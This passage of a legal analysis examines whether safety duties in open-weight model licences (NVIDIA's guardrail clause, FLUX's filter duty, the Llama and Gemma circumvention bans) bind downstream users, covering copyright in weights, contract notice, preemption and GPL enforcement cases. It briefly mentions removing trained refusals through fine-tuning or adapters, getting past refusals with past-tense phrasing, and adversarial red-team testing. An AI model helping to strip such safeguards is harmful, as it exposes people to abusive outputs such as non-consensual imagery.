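Even if NVIDIA won that argument, it might gain little. The clause applies to a person who bypasses, disables or weakens a guardrail, and the company at the end of the chain did none of these. The person who compressed the model to 4 bits might have breached the clause, if compression weakened the refusals further. But the company could keep running the model without breaching it, because NVIDIA doesn't require users to check a model's safeguards before using it.

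### The FLUX duty to filter or review

Black Forest Labs' safety duty applies to anyone who uses a model, even if they have not modified it. The company's first licence for open weights, published in 2024, did not include this duty. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 [dev] Non-Commercial License* banned certain uses, including surveillance and military purposes, and extended its restrictions to derivatives. It also forbade users to circumvent any "security or protection" that the company used in connection with the model, or to "enable functionality disabled by" the model.

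The company added the filter duty in June 2025. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 Kontext [dev]*, the announcement of an image-editing model, said the licence now required content filters or manual review "to prevent the creation and dissemination of unlawful or infringing content". The change seems to have caused less resentment than NVIDIA's clause, at least in one Hugging Face discussion of the new version. In *Licence v-1.1 removes "commercial outputs" line*, Dodome and the other participants complained about the wording on commercial use of images, but nobody objected to the filters.

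Black Forest Labs' *FLUX Non-Commercial License v2.1*, which covers models released in 2026, lets people use or distribute a model or derivative "if" they either maintain filters to prevent unlawful or infringing content or make sure that a person or automated system reviews the output for such content before it is shared. Where the law requires it, they must also disclose that AI made the images. The word "if" makes this a condition of the permission rather than a separate promise.

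The licence also avoids the gap in NVIDIA's section 3.3. Anyone who passes on a derivative must supply the licence and state that Black Forest Labs grants the recipient's rights directly, much as under the GPL. Distributors can add terms only if they don't conflict with Black Forest Labs' terms. So if the hobbyist had fine-tuned FLUX, the person who compressed the result would owe the filter duty to Black Forest Labs, assuming the licence binds them. The company at the end of the chain would need a commercial licence, because the free one excludes business use.

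The commercial terms contain the same duty and give Black Forest Labs more control. The *Self-Hosted Commercial License Terms* (2025) let the company require customers to use filters that it provides or endorses. Customers must report how many images they generate, and they may not distribute derivatives to third parties. They must also delete a model and its derivatives when the licence ends or the company tells them to. The *EU Self-Hosted Commercial License Terms* (2026), revised on 26 August, keep the duty but allow the company to impose only "reasonable" filters.

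A filter duty is easier to apply than a duty to preserve refusals, because an inspector can check whether a filter is running without comparing the model before and after a modification. But the duty does not protect the model's own safety behaviour. Black Forest Labs fine-tunes its models to suppress certain concepts so that they resist requests for sexual images of children, or of real people who have not consented. Someone who weakened this resistance could still satisfy the filter duty by screening the output. If they weakened it deliberately, for example with an adapter trained on such images, they would probably breach the separate ban on enabling disabled functionality, which remains in version 2.1. The filters also only have to catch unlawful or infringing content, so the licence does not require anyone to block lawful material that the original model avoided.

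The company's own tests give some support to the filter duty. Black Forest Labs' *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) reports on nearly 4,000 adversarial prompts that an outside firm, Cinder, ran on the company's models and those of several competitors. Safety fine-tuning had reduced the number of successful attacks by 77 to 98 per cent compared with earlier versions of the same models, and further tests suggested that ordinary moderation at the point of use could remove nearly all of the rest. The evaluation did not directly measure how well the models' resistance survives fine-tuning or adapters, the cases in which a filter outside the model would matter most.

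Within the same model family, whether safeguards are required depends on the licence. In January 2026 Black Forest Labs released FLUX.2 [klein] in sizes of 4 and 9 billion parameters. The company's model card, *FLUX.2 klein base 4B*, says that people must use filters or manual review with the 9B models, which carry the non-commercial licence. It only encourages this for the 4B models, which carry Apache 2.0. The card also lists prohibited uses of the 4B model and its derivatives, but adds that nothing in the card restricts the licence.

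Enforcement depends on knowing who uses the models. In the card for Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 Krea [dev]*, the company says it may approach "known deployers" at random to verify that they have filters or reviewers in place. That could work for a business with a public website, but not for a person generating images at home. The company also sends takedown requests to websites and services that misuse its models. Victims can't enforce the duty themselves, because version 2.1 of the licence expressly gives third parties no rights. If someone turned a woman's photograph into a fake nude, she could not sue the operator for failing to run a filter, though she might have other claims.

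People can also obtain the models without going through the company's access controls. Black Forest Labs makes users accept its conditions before they download FLUX.2 [dev] from Hugging Face. Unsloth, which makes fine-tuning tools, published *FLUX.2 dev*, a mirror of the same weights, so that people can download them without that step. Unsloth includes the licence and notes that the terms are unchanged. But people who download the mirror never click to accept the terms, so Black Forest Labs would have to rely on the clause that treats downloading or using the model as agreement.

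### Bans on circumvention and duties to report

Meta's acceptable use policy for Llama 3.2, released in September 2024, has a ban similar to the FLUX ban on circumvention. It prohibits intentionally circumventing or removing safety measures, or enabling functions that Meta has disabled. "Safety measures" is broad enough to include trained refusals, so a person who deliberately strips them probably violates the policy. The hobbyist removed the refusals by accident and so does not violate it. Someone who later discovers the accident and does nothing has arguably not circumvented anything either.

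Google's prohibited use policy for Gemma similarly bans attempts to override or circumvent safety filters, and intentional efforts to make the model or a derivative violate the policy. The word "filters" describes separate programs better than trained behaviour, but the second prohibition could apply to someone who fine-tunes a model to produce forbidden content. It would be harder to apply to someone who removes a model's refusals and leaves others to decide what to ask it.

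Google's terms still apply to at least one model that a large company has modified. Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety, which NVIDIA released in June 2026 to act as a guardrail for other models, is a fine-tuned version of Gemma 3. NVIDIA acknowledges that Google's terms and prohibited use policy apply to the model in addition to OpenMDW-1.1. Although NVIDIA has dropped its own guardrail clause, Google's ban on circumventing safety filters therefore still applies to this model.

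The 2023 ImpACT licences from the Allen Institute for AI (AI2), a non-profit research institute, instead required people who made derivatives to complete a Derivative Impact Report. Like BigCode's requirement to document changes, this did not oblige anyone to keep a safeguard. AI2 released its OLMo language models under Apache 2.0 in February 2024. In April, it moved its training dataset Dolma from an ImpACT licence to ODC-BY, an attribution licence.

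### No duty to repair a model

None of these licences requires anyone to restore safety behaviour that a modification has weakened. NVIDIA's October 2025 clause allowed a modifier to replace a guardrail, but the lack of a replacement was grounds for ending the licence. A modifier who learned months later that refusals had weakened did not have to retrain the model, and the text did not provide for regaining the licence by doing so.

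Black Forest Labs' licence terms come closest to requiring repairs, since users who choose filters must "implement and maintain" them. Someone whose filter stopped working would have to fix it or start reviewing the output, but could do either without changing the model. Under the commercial terms, the company can order the deletion of a faulty model. Customers may buy updated versions but do not have to, and the company does not promise to produce any.

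The table sets out the duties as they apply to people whom the licence or policy validly binds.

| Terms | Duty | Who owes it | Standard | Sanction | Still in use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Open Model License, January and April 2025 | Do not weaken guardrails | Anyone who weakens one | Any reduction in efficacy | Automatic loss of rights | Replaced by the October 2025 text |
| NVIDIA Open Model License, October 2025 | Keep guardrails or replace them | Anyone who weakens one; unclear for people who receive only a derivative | "Substantially similar" and appropriate to the use | Automatic loss of rights | On some older models; absent from NVIDIA's later licences |
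| FLUX non-commercial licence, version 2.1 | Filter or review output | Everyone who uses or distributes the model or a derivative | Prevent, or check for, unlawful or infringing content | Automatic loss of rights; must stop all use | Yes |
| FLUX commercial terms | Filter or review output, with the company's own filters if it requires them | Paying customers | Same as above | Must delete the model and derivatives if the licence ends | Yes, in the EU terms of August 2026 |
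| Llama 3.2 use policy | Do not remove or circumvent safety measures | Everyone who accepts the Llama terms | Intentional acts only | Meta may end the licence | For Llama 3.2; Meta's open model of August 2026 uses Apache 2.0 |
| Gemma prohibited use policy | Do not circumvent safety filters | Everyone who uses Gemma or a derivative | Attempts to circumvent, or intentional misuse | Google may end the licence and require deletion | For older Gemma models and their derivatives; Gemma 4 uses Apache 2.0 |

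## Whether the law binds people who never dealt with the licensor

A licence's safety duty binds someone who never dealt with the licensor only if the law gives it that effect. Copyright could give it that effect, as it does for the GPL. If developers have no copyright in model weights, they have to show that the recipient agreed to their terms.

Henderson, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Lemley, who teaches law at Stanford, doubt in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) that most model licences would succeed on either basis. They think the "responsible AI" restrictions in many open-weight licences are probably unenforceable and urge developers not to rely on them heavily.

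### The case against copyright in weights

US copyright law protects only works with a human author. The Copyright Office said in 2023 guidance that a person must have exercised "creative control" over a work and "actually formed" its traditional elements. The Office compared prompting an AI system to instructing a commissioned artist. Someone who asks for a poem about copyright law in the style of Shakespeare does not choose its rhymes or structure.

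Henderson and Lemley think the same reasoning could apply to training. Developers choose the data and the method, but an automated process adjusts the model's weights, which are billions of initially random numbers, and nobody picks the individual values. Researchers who want a model to express a political viewpoint, for example, collect texts that express it and update the weights until the model tends to express it too. They instruct a process, much as a person who writes a prompt does.

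The courts have not decided the point. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a federal court refused copyright to an image that the applicant said a machine had created on its own. The Supreme Court later declined to hear the case, a decision that sets no precedent. A developer could also distinguish the ruling by pointing to its own choices, since Thaler claimed no human author.

Even if a court finds that weights have a human author, they may be too functional for copyright to protect, because they are instructions for calculating an output from an input. Copyright does not cover a procedure, process, system or method of operation, and courts have denied protection to purely functional parts of software. Safety behaviour looks especially hard to protect under these rules. A developer may own the copyright in the sample refusals its staff wrote for training, but the model's resulting tendency to refuse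 is a behaviour, not a copy of those texts.

Choosing another country's law may not help, because scholars cited by Henderson and Lemley have raised similar doubts about weights under EU and Canadian copyright law.

### The best arguments for protection

A developer could compare weights to object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs. Object code is functional and hard for people to read, but copying it infringes copyright. People who download a model also copy all of it, whereas the defendants who won software cases on functionality had usually copied only an interface or some other element. Henderson and Lemley reply that object code is a translation of something a programmer wrote, while weights have no human-written original. This reply is good on authorship but weaker on function, since object code is functional too, so a court would probably decide the case on authorship.

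The developer might argue for authorship by analogy with photography. In 1884 the Supreme Court upheld copyright in a portrait of Oscar Wilde because the photographer had chosen the pose, costume and lighting, although a camera made the image. A developer also makes many choices, such as which training data to use and which answers to reward. But unlike a photographer, who can foresee the picture, a developer cannot foresee the weights that training will produce. The argument would be stronger for edits that developers make by hand to particular behaviours. Henderson and Lemley acknowledge that such edits are possible but say they affect only a subset of what a model does.

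A developer might instead claim the training dataset as a compilation. US law protects a compilation if someone selected or arranged its contents creatively, but it has no separate right in databases. Most datasets begin with text that software collected from the web and filtered, which leaves little creative selection to protect. Even a protected dataset would not help much, because the weights would count as a derivative work only if they were substantially similar to the dataset. The European Union has a database right, but its Court of Justice held in *British Horseracing Board v. William Hill* (2004) that investment in creating data doesn't count towards it. Training creates the weights, so this right may not cover them either.

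Developers could also write their own texts, train a model to memorise them and claim that the weights contain a copy. Henderson and Lemley doubt that any developer would try this, because authors who sue AI companies make the same argument about their own books. Courts disagree on whether weights can contain copies. The Decoder reported that, within days of each other, a Munich court accepted the idea in a case about song lyrics and the UK's High Court rejected it in Getty Images' case against Stability AI.

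A ruling that model weights contain copies of training data would mostly help the people whose works are in that data. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) points out that, if a model contains a copy of a protected work, downloading the weights to a company's server makes another copy. The company could then comply with every term of the developer's licence and still infringe the rights of an author not mentioned in it.

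The software supplied with a model is the part most likely to have copyright protection. But many other programs can run the same weights, and users can write their own. *Google v. Oracle* (2021) suggests that writing a compatible program would be fair use. Terms attached to the software would therefore bind only people who keep using it. In the example chain, the person who compressed the hobbyist's model may well have already switched to other software.

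Meta has acted as though it had rights in its weights. In March 2023 it sent copyright takedown requests to unofficial sites hosting its Llama model. It gave up as copies spread and people contested the requests, so the episode did not settle whether those rights exist.

### Rights outside copyright

A Beijing court has protected a model's parameters without relying on copyright. Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok, had a model that turned users' faces into animated characters, and it sued Yiruike, whose B612 app offered a similar effect. China IP Law Update's *Artificial Intelligence Models Can Be Protected with the Anti-Unfair Competition Law* reported that the Beijing Intellectual Property Court ruled for Douyin on appeal on 31 March 2025. The court held that Article 2 of China's Anti-Unfair Competition Law protected the model and that copyright law did not.

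National Law Review reports that the court found that the two models were nearly identical in their architecture and convolutional layer data, and that Yiruike offered no evidence of substantial differences. According to Mondaq's summary, the court treated the structure and parameters of Douyin's model as a competitive advantage built through extensive training. It found that Yiruike harmed Douyin's interests and violated business ethics by using them to make a substitute. In September 2025, the Supreme People's Court included a case on AI model weights in a list of typical cases, which it publishes to help courts across China apply the law consistently (China IP Law Update, *China's Supreme People's Court Releases Typical Cases of Unfair Competition in 2025*).

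This kind of claim doesn't depend on an agreement, so a developer could in principle bring it against someone with whom it has no contract. But a developer that publishes weights has invited people to copy them, and most people who modify them are not building a rival product. To enforce a safety duty this way, the developer would have to persuade a court that weakening a model's refusals is itself unfair competition, which the Beijing ruling does not establish.

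Trade secret law is even less useful. It can protect a model that a company keeps on its own servers, but publishing the weights gives up the secret.

Section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act also forbids people to circumvent technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. A developer might argue that its model has memorised protected texts, that trained refusals control access to them, and that anyone who removes the refusals breaks this law. Henderson and Lemley consider such a claim unlikely to succeed. People can get past refusals by accident during normal use, for instance by putting a request in the past tense, and limiting what a model outputs is different from preventing access to what it contains. Researchers were worried enough about such claims to ask the Copyright Office for an exemption, and the US Department of Justice asked for one too.

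### Agreement by click and by notice

Without copyright or a similar right, the developer needs a contract. Most US courts enforce a website's terms if users had reasonable notice of them and the link was conspicuous. A click on "I agree" is better evidence of agreement than a link, and a person who clicks has probably made a contract. Henderson and Lemley report that Meta and Stability AI require such a click before people can download their models from the official repositories.

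Many later users never reach that page. They may get the weights from a mirror or inside another product, and people regularly re-upload models with the licence changed or missing. Henderson and Lemley found that Stable Diffusion was available through a third-party interface with no terms on the page. This is a problem because, as they write, "IP rights operate against the world, but contracts don't."

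Meta, Google and Black Forest Labs try to solve this with licences that treat use as acceptance. That can work only if the user had notice of the terms. Chae and colleagues cite *Nguyen v. Barnes & Noble* (2014), in which the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, refused to bind a customer to terms that the bookseller's website merely linked to. Someone who knows that a model comes with Meta's terms and uses it anyway is in a weak position, but someone who found the same weights under a new name with no licence attached has a good argument that they agreed to nothing.

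A duty to pass on notices therefore matters for contract law as well as record-keeping. If every uploader includes the licence and displays "Built with Llama", Meta can argue that the last user in the chain knew about its terms. If one uploader leaves them out, that weakens the argument against everyone who gets the model from that uploader.

A 2024 case, *Meta v. Bright Data*, shows how courts may treat people who get access to something without first accepting its terms. Meta claimed that Bright Data had breached its terms by scraping Facebook and Instagram. The court rejected the claim because Bright Data could reach the public pages without logging in or holding an account subject to the terms. A company that gets a model from a mirror site could make a similar argument.

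The developer may still have a claim against the person who agreed to the licence. That person might have broken a promise to pass on the terms, and anyone who deliberately helped them break that promise might also be liable. But suing an individual or a small business would often achieve little, and it wouldn't bind the people who already have the weights.

Courts have occasionally enforced restrictions on an object or a piece of software against later owners, but they generally disfavour such restrictions when the person imposing them doesn't own the thing. If developers own nothing in the weights, Henderson and Lemley see no property to which such a restriction could attach.

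### When copyright law overrides a contract

Even a person who clicked "I agree" may be able to escape the terms. Contract law in the United States is state law, and section 301(a) of the federal Copyright Act preempts, or displaces, state-law rights equivalent to copyright. Most courts ask whether the claim requires an "extra element" that makes it different in kind from a claim about copying.

Preemption may apply even if copyright does not cover weights. Courts regularly apply it to material that falls within the general subject matter of copyright but does not qualify for protection, such as facts and ideas. Henderson and Lemley think this makes sense, because otherwise a company could use a contract to regain control over things that Congress left free for everyone.

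The federal appeals courts disagree about how far this goes. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a man bought a telephone directory on disc, with a licence that barred commercial use, and sold access to the listings online. The Seventh Circuit enforced the licence, reasoning that a contract binds only its parties and so is not equivalent to a right against the whole world. A developer would want its case heard by a court that follows this decision, as many courts do.

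The Second Circuit, which covers New York, took a different view in *ML Genius v. Google* (2022). Genius publishes song lyrics that its users transcribe, but it does not own the copyright in them. It claimed that Google had breached Genius's terms of service by displaying the transcriptions in search results. The court held that copyright law preempted the claim because Genius was trying to control reproduction. The Sixth Circuit also rejects the *ProCD* approach, and Henderson and Lemley think the Ninth Circuit may do so too. A promise to pay often saves a contract from preemption, but people who download open-weight models usually don't promise to pay.

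In May 2024 a California district judge, William Alsup, used a different test in *X Corp. v. Bright Data*. He asked whether enforcing the contract would obstruct the purposes of copyright law. X wanted to stop Bright Data from scraping and selling posts that belonged to X's users. Alsup held that X was trying to create a private copyright system through "a massive regime of adhesive terms", meaning terms that users cannot negotiate. He distinguished this from an arm's-length contract between two sophisticated parties. He also said that state privacy laws should survive because they serve a different purpose.

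A standard licence that a developer offers to everyone who downloads a model looks more like X's terms than like a negotiated contract. Whether a term is preempted may also depend on what it restricts. Henderson and Lemley consider bans on building competing models the most vulnerable to preemption. They think responsible-use terms are more likely to survive, since a ban on impersonating people, for example, protects privacy rather than control over copying.

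A duty to keep safeguards seems harder to defend than a use ban. NVIDIA's guardrail clause limited how people could change a model, and making adapted versions is a right that copyright reserves to owners. In the Second Circuit, a defendant could argue that NVIDIA was claiming a copyright it did not have. NVIDIA could answer that the clause protected the public, but its case would be stronger if the clause regulated how people ran the model, as Black Forest Labs' filter duty does.

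Developers have reasons to avoid a test case. Many train their models on text scraped from websites whose terms may forbid it. If such a developer sued to enforce its licence, a loss could weaken its other terms of use, while a win could help websites enforce their terms against it.

### Usage policies beside Apache 2.0

Alibaba publishes most of its Qwen models under Apache 2.0 and lists forbidden uses in a separate policy. Chae and colleagues found that neither the licence terms nor the model cards refer to this policy.

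The licence probably overrides the policy because of how it is worded. Section 2 grants everyone permission to copy, modify and distribute the work, subject only to the terms of "this License", which Apache 2.0 defines as sections 1 to 9. Alibaba's policy is not in those sections. Section 4 sets out what people must do when they redistribute the work, and does not mention forbidden uses. The permission is also irrevocable, so Alibaba could not withdraw it from someone who ignored the policy.

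Chae and colleagues also rely on section 9, which they read as making acceptance unnecessary, but that section concerns warranties and support that redistributors may choose to offer. Sections 2 and 4 are enough to support their conclusion without it.

Apache 2.0 doesn't stop two parties from making a separate contract. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) explains that developers make such policies binding by including them in terms of service or in a licence. Alibaba could bind customers of a hosted service through its terms of service, and might bind people who clicked to accept the policy before downloading a model. Anyone who received the weights from those people could rely on Apache 2.0 alone. Putting the policy in the model card would not be enough because, as Klyman notes, model cards are not enforceable contracts.

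Klyman distinguishes acceptable use policies, which apply to users, from model behaviour policies, which apply to the model. Developers often train a model to refuse requests that would violate their use policy, and so build part of the policy into the weights. For a model under Apache 2.0, those refusals may be the only part of the policy that reliably reaches someone who never dealt with the developer, and the licence allows anyone to remove them.

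A model released under a permissive licence may still be subject to other terms. DeepSeek's distilled models carry an MIT licence, but Chae and colleagues note that the licences of their base models also apply. If those terms are legally binding, DeepSeek can't release users from them.

### Who may enforce OpenRAIL-M

Mitchell points out in *Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary* that OpenRAIL-M's "enforceable provision" clause does not say who must be able to enforce the use restrictions. The clause may mean that the distributor must be able to enforce them, or only that the distributor must include them, leaving the general law to decide who can sue. In a contract dispute, that would normally be the distributor. In a copyright dispute, it would be the copyright owner, who could be the original developer or someone who later improved the model.

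Mitchell imagines that BigScience releases a model, another company improves it, and someone uses the improved version to harass him online. He can't tell from the licence whether he or BigScience could sue the harasser, or whether BigScience could sue the company for failing to act. His own claim would depend on whether the law treats victims as intended third-party beneficiaries of the licence, a question the Software Freedom Conservancy has raised about the GPL in its suit against the television maker Vizio.

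Under the licence, distributors must also "require" their users to comply with the restrictions. Mitchell would have distributors require users to *agree* to comply, because lawyers recognise "agree" as contract language. He could argue either that "require" obliges a distributor to sue violators or that it only obliges the distributor to warn them.

He sketches a stronger licence that would require distributors to bind their users, enforce the terms and report suspected violations to the original developer. It would also let the developer enforce the terms indirectly and let people harmed by misuse enforce them directly. Similar provisions could support a preservation duty. If the hobbyist in the example chain had to report weakened refusals, the developer would at least find out about them. But these provisions would bind only people who had agreed to them or needed permission.

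The lawyer Kate Downing stated a broader objection in the title of her 2023 essay, *AI Licensing Can't Balance "Open" with "Responsible"*. Henderson and Lemley cite the essay as earlier work questioning whether responsible-use terms are enforceable.

The RAIL Initiative wants these licences to be for models and datasets what open-source licences are for code, and says they give developers a way to control inappropriate uses. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues argue in *Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses is Necessary* that such licences need standard clauses to be widely adopted. Standard wording could settle Mitchell's questions about who may sue, but it can't create a copyright or make someone who never dealt with the licensor agree to the terms.

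Mitchell himself makes a better argument for the licences, which is that a credible threat of legal action can deter people even if nobody sues, as long as they read the terms and a court could reach them. A large company might follow a licence of doubtful validity because compliance costs less than a lawsuit. A hobbyist is less likely to know about the threat or take it seriously.

### Conditions, promises and termination

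If a court does find copyright in the weights, the developer's remedies depend on whether the safety duty is a condition of the permission or a separate promise. The licence in *Jacobsen v. Katzer* let people copy model-railway software "provided that" they credited the authors and described their changes, and the court treated these requirements as conditions.

The wording of a licence term may not be enough to make breaking it an infringement of copyright. In *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), the Ninth Circuit held that breaking a licence term infringes copyright only if the term is connected to the owner's exclusive rights. The terms for the game World of Warcraft banned bots, programs that play automatically. The court treated the ban as a contractual promise, because a player who uses a bot breaks the game's rules without infringing its copyright.

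On this test, OpenRAIL-M's ban on medical advice looks like a promise, since copyright does not give anyone control over medical advice. Black Forest Labs wrote its filter duty as a condition, but a court might treat it as a promise too, because the duty concerns how people handle a model's output. A duty to preserve safeguards is more closely tied to copyright because it limits modification. That tie would help a developer that owned the weights, but would make preemption more likely if the developer had only a contract.

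Without copyright, ending the licence is also a much weaker remedy, because people who don't need permission to use the model lose nothing when the licence ends. A developer would have to rely on a promise to delete the model or stop using it, such as those in Google's and Black Forest Labs' terms, and could enforce that promise only against people who made it.

Damages for breach of contract would probably be small, because a developer that gives its model away would struggle to show what it lost when a hobbyist weakened the model's refusals. Mitchell notes that a lawsuit may win no money, only the violator's promise to stop, backed by the threat of punishment for contempt of court.

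### The example chain with and without copyright

In this version of the example chain, the preservation duty is a condition of the permission, and the hobbyist clicked to accept it before fine-tuning the model. As before, the second person compresses the fine-tuned model and leaves the licence field blank.

If copyright covers the weights, the hobbyist infringed that copyright by publishing a model with weaker refusals. Ignorance is no defence to infringement under US law, though it can reduce the damages. The second person also needed permission to copy and distribute the model, and broke the licence by not including it with the model.

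The blank licence field gives the company no permission, so the company needs a licence from the developer to keep using the model. A direct licence like the GPL's could give it one on the developer's terms, even though the people who passed the model on broke the rules. Under OpenRAIL-M's arrangement, the company might have no licence. In that case, the developer could ask a court to stop it from using the model, even though it never modified the model or saw the duty.

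Before suing in the United States over a work of US origin, the developer would have to apply to register its copyright. It would then have to persuade the Copyright Office that a human authored the weights, or go to court after a refusal.

Even if copyright doesn't cover the weights, the hobbyist has made a contract by clicking. A court that follows *ProCD* might enforce the duty, while a court in the Second Circuit might hold that copyright law preempts it. If the developer won, it would still have trouble proving a loss.

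Whether the second person is bound depends on what was on the hobbyist's page. If it displayed the licence prominently, the developer could argue that this person accepted the terms by using the model. If the page did not mention the terms, the developer probably has no claim.

The company has the best defence. It needed no permission to copy the weights, and because the licence field was blank, it never saw any terms that it could have accepted. It is therefore free to run the model with its weakened refusals. Under copyright, the blank field would have left it without permission.

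## What courts have done with copyleft and model licences

Courts in Germany, the United States and France have enforced the GPL against companies that broke its terms. Most claimants owned the copyright in the code, and most complained that a company had distributed their work without its source code or licence. Developers who want to enforce safety duties can learn from these cases how to stop a violator, what they might recover and who can sue. Cases about AI models are far less helpful, because model developers have hardly ever tried to enforce their licences in court.

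### Suits by copyright holders

Harald Welte, who wrote part of the Linux kernel's firewall, brought the first important cases. In 2004 the Munich District Court barred Sitecom from distributing a wireless router containing his code unless it complied with the GPL. Sitecom had lost its permission by breaking the terms, so continuing to distribute the code infringed Welte's copyright. In 2006 a Frankfurt court ordered D-Link to reimburse what Welte had spent on pursuing a similar violation, including buying and testing the device. Welte had never dealt with either company, but because his claims were for copyright infringement, he didn't need to show that they had agreed to anything.

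The first large group of American defendants sold devices containing BusyBox, a set of small programs common in home electronics. Software Freedom Conservancy, a New York non-profit that supports free software, sued 14 companies in December 2009. Linux Today's *The GPL Wins Again* reported that 13 had settled or were in productive talks by the time a federal court ruled against the last, the television maker Westinghouse. The court awarded $90,000 in damages, prohibited further distribution and ordered Westinghouse to hand over its remaining infringing televisions. It was a default judgment, made without opposing arguments because Westinghouse had stopped defending itself.

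In *Artifex v. Hancom* (2017), a federal court in California let a copyleft licensor sue for breach of contract as well as copyright infringement. Artifex offers Ghostscript, a program for processing PDF files, free under a copyleft licence called the GPL. It also sells commercial licences to companies that don't want to share their own code. The South Korean company Hancom built Ghostscript into its word processor but neither paid nor published its source. The court allowed the contract claim partly because Hancom had publicly described its use as licensed under the GPL. The parties settled before trial. Artifex could measure its loss by the fee Hancom had avoided. A developer like Black Forest Labs, which sells commercial licences to its image models, could do the same, but one that gives its model to everyone for free would have no lost fee to point to.

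French courts took much longer to reach a result. Entr'Ouvert, a small software cooperative, sued the telecommunications company Orange in 2011, alleging that Orange had breached the GPL by using the cooperative's identity-management library in a government web portal. Lower courts held that Entr'Ouvert could sue only for breach of contract. France's highest civil court overturned that in 2022, and in February 2024 the Paris Court of Appeal ordered Orange to pay €650,000. This is a large sum for a GPL case, but few individual developers could sustain a 13-year lawsuit.

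Patrick McHardy, another Linux firewall developer, showed how a copyright holder can abuse these powers. He approached companies in Germany over small violations and had them sign promises to comply, with a penalty for each future breach. He then found further violations and collected the penalties. His fellow firewall developers suspended him from their core team in 2016, and in 2018 he withdrew a case against the electronics company Geniatech after appeal judges in Cologne expressed doubts about it. Linux uses GPL version 2, but many kernel developers responded by promising violators the grace periods in version 3. NVIDIA's guardrail clause had no grace period. Since benign fine-tuning can weaken refusals, a litigant like McHardy who owned the rights to a popular model under such a clause could have threatened many people who fine-tuned it.

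### A chess engine with a new neural network

The GPL case closest to a dispute over a modified AI model concerned Stockfish, a free chess engine licensed under GPL version 3. In 2021 the German company ChessBase began selling an engine called Fat Fritz 2. Stockfish's *Statement on Fat Fritz 2* described it as a derivative of Stockfish with a few changed lines of code, including the engine's name and list of authors. ChessBase had also supplied a new neural network. In such engines, the network estimates how good a position is, and the code searches through possible moves.

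Two leading Stockfish developers, Tord Romstad and Stéphane Nicolet, sued ChessBase in Munich. They wanted the court to enforce the licence clause that ends a violator's permission, Stockfish explained after the case. The developers gave the court evidence that ChessBase had copied extensive parts of their code into Fat Fritz 2 and an older product, Houdini 6. Few customers knew they were paying for a modified version of a free program, according to Stockfish's *Our lawsuit against ChessBase*.

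The court held a hearing in July 2022. Lichess, a free chess website, sent a developer to watch. Its report, *Stockfish vs ChessBase, Round 1*, included an interview with ChessBase's chief executive, Matthias Wüllenweber. He admitted that the company had entangled its new network with the engine and called this a clear violation.

The parties settled that November on these terms:

- ChessBase admitted that it had not complied with the GPL and agreed not to distribute any product containing Stockfish until 7 November 2023, as ChessTech's *Chessbase won’t have Stockfish for a year* (2022) reported. After that it could use Stockfish again under the GPL.
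- It paid no damages, and each side covered its own legal costs.
- It agreed to put notices about the licence and the settlement on its websites, appoint a free-software compliance officer and list its products that contain free software.
- The settlement named Software Freedom Conservancy as the trusted third party to check ChessBase's future source code releases, according to Software Freedom Conservancy's *SFC Named as Trusted Party To Verify Future Corresponding Source* (2022).
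- For future violations, ChessBase must pay a penalty to the Free Software Foundation Europe (FSFE), a campaign group. FSFE (2022) said that Stockfish would set the amount.

Stockfish's developers gave up any claim to money, and in return ChessBase agreed to employ a compliance officer and accept an outside inspector, neither of which the GPL requires. A model developer with a strong copyright claim could bargain in the same way, for example by restoring a company's licence only if an independent laboratory tested its next few releases for weakened refusals.

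A model developer might not have so strong a claim. ChessBase had copied code written by people, which copyright plainly covers, and added its own weights. A fine-tuner copies the weights, whose copyright status is doubtful. A ruling on whether the GPL also covered ChessBase's network might have mattered to model developers. FOSSA, a company that sells licence-compliance tools, asked the open-source lawyer Heather Meeker about this while the case was pending, but the parties settled, so the court never had to decide.

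### Whether a buyer can enforce the GPL

In all these cases the copyright holders sued or took part. Software Freedom Conservancy is now asking a California court to let people who bought a product enforce the GPL as well.

An employee of Software Freedom Conservancy bought a Vizio television in March 2018 and found no source code for the Linux software inside. Vizio eventually sent six supposedly complete versions of the code, none of which would fully compile, according to the complaint as summarised by the trade publication PPC Land. Vizio stopped replying in January 2020. On 19 October 2021 the Conservancy sued for breach of contract, seeking the source code but no money. It owns no copyright in the software and claims instead as a third-party beneficiary, someone outside a contract who may enforce it because it was meant to benefit them.

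Vizio first argued that this was really a copyright claim, which only a copyright owner could bring. A federal judge disagreed in May 2022 and sent the case back to state court. Judge Sandy Leal of Orange County Superior Court reached the same conclusion on 29 December 2023 in *Software Freedom Conservancy, Inc. vs. Vizio, Inc* (2023). Copyright lets owners stop others from copying but gives nobody a right to receive source code, so the promise to supply it was the "extra element" that saves a contract claim from preemption. Leal relied on *Artifex* and on *Versata v. Ameriprise* (2014), in which a Texas federal court had called the GPL's source requirement an affirmative promise that copyright law doesn't impose.

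A licensor could use this reasoning when drafting a safety duty. A licence that required modifiers to publish safety-test results or supply a filter with every copy would create an obligation that copyright law does not contain, so it would be less exposed to preemption than a clause that only forbids weakening the model's refusals.

Leal then considered whether buyers could sue. The California Supreme Court held in *Goonewardene v. ADP* (2019) that people outside a contract who want to sue under it must show that they would benefit from the contract, that benefiting them was a motivating purpose of the parties, and that letting them sue fits the contract's objectives and the parties' reasonable expectations. Vizio contested only the third requirement. It argued that the copyright holders could sue for themselves and that a ruling for the Conservancy could lead to tens of thousands of lawsuits.

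Leal answered that copyright holders have no economic incentive to enforce the source-code requirement, because they would pay for the lawsuit and other people would get the code. She also noted that the GPL requires distributors to offer the source to "any third party". But she found only that the Conservancy had enough evidence to go to trial, not that buyers may sue. The law firm DLA Piper read the order this way in *SFC v. Vizio survives motion for summary judgment on third-party beneficiary issue* (2024). heise online's *TV Software* later described buyers' rights as established, which overstates the order.

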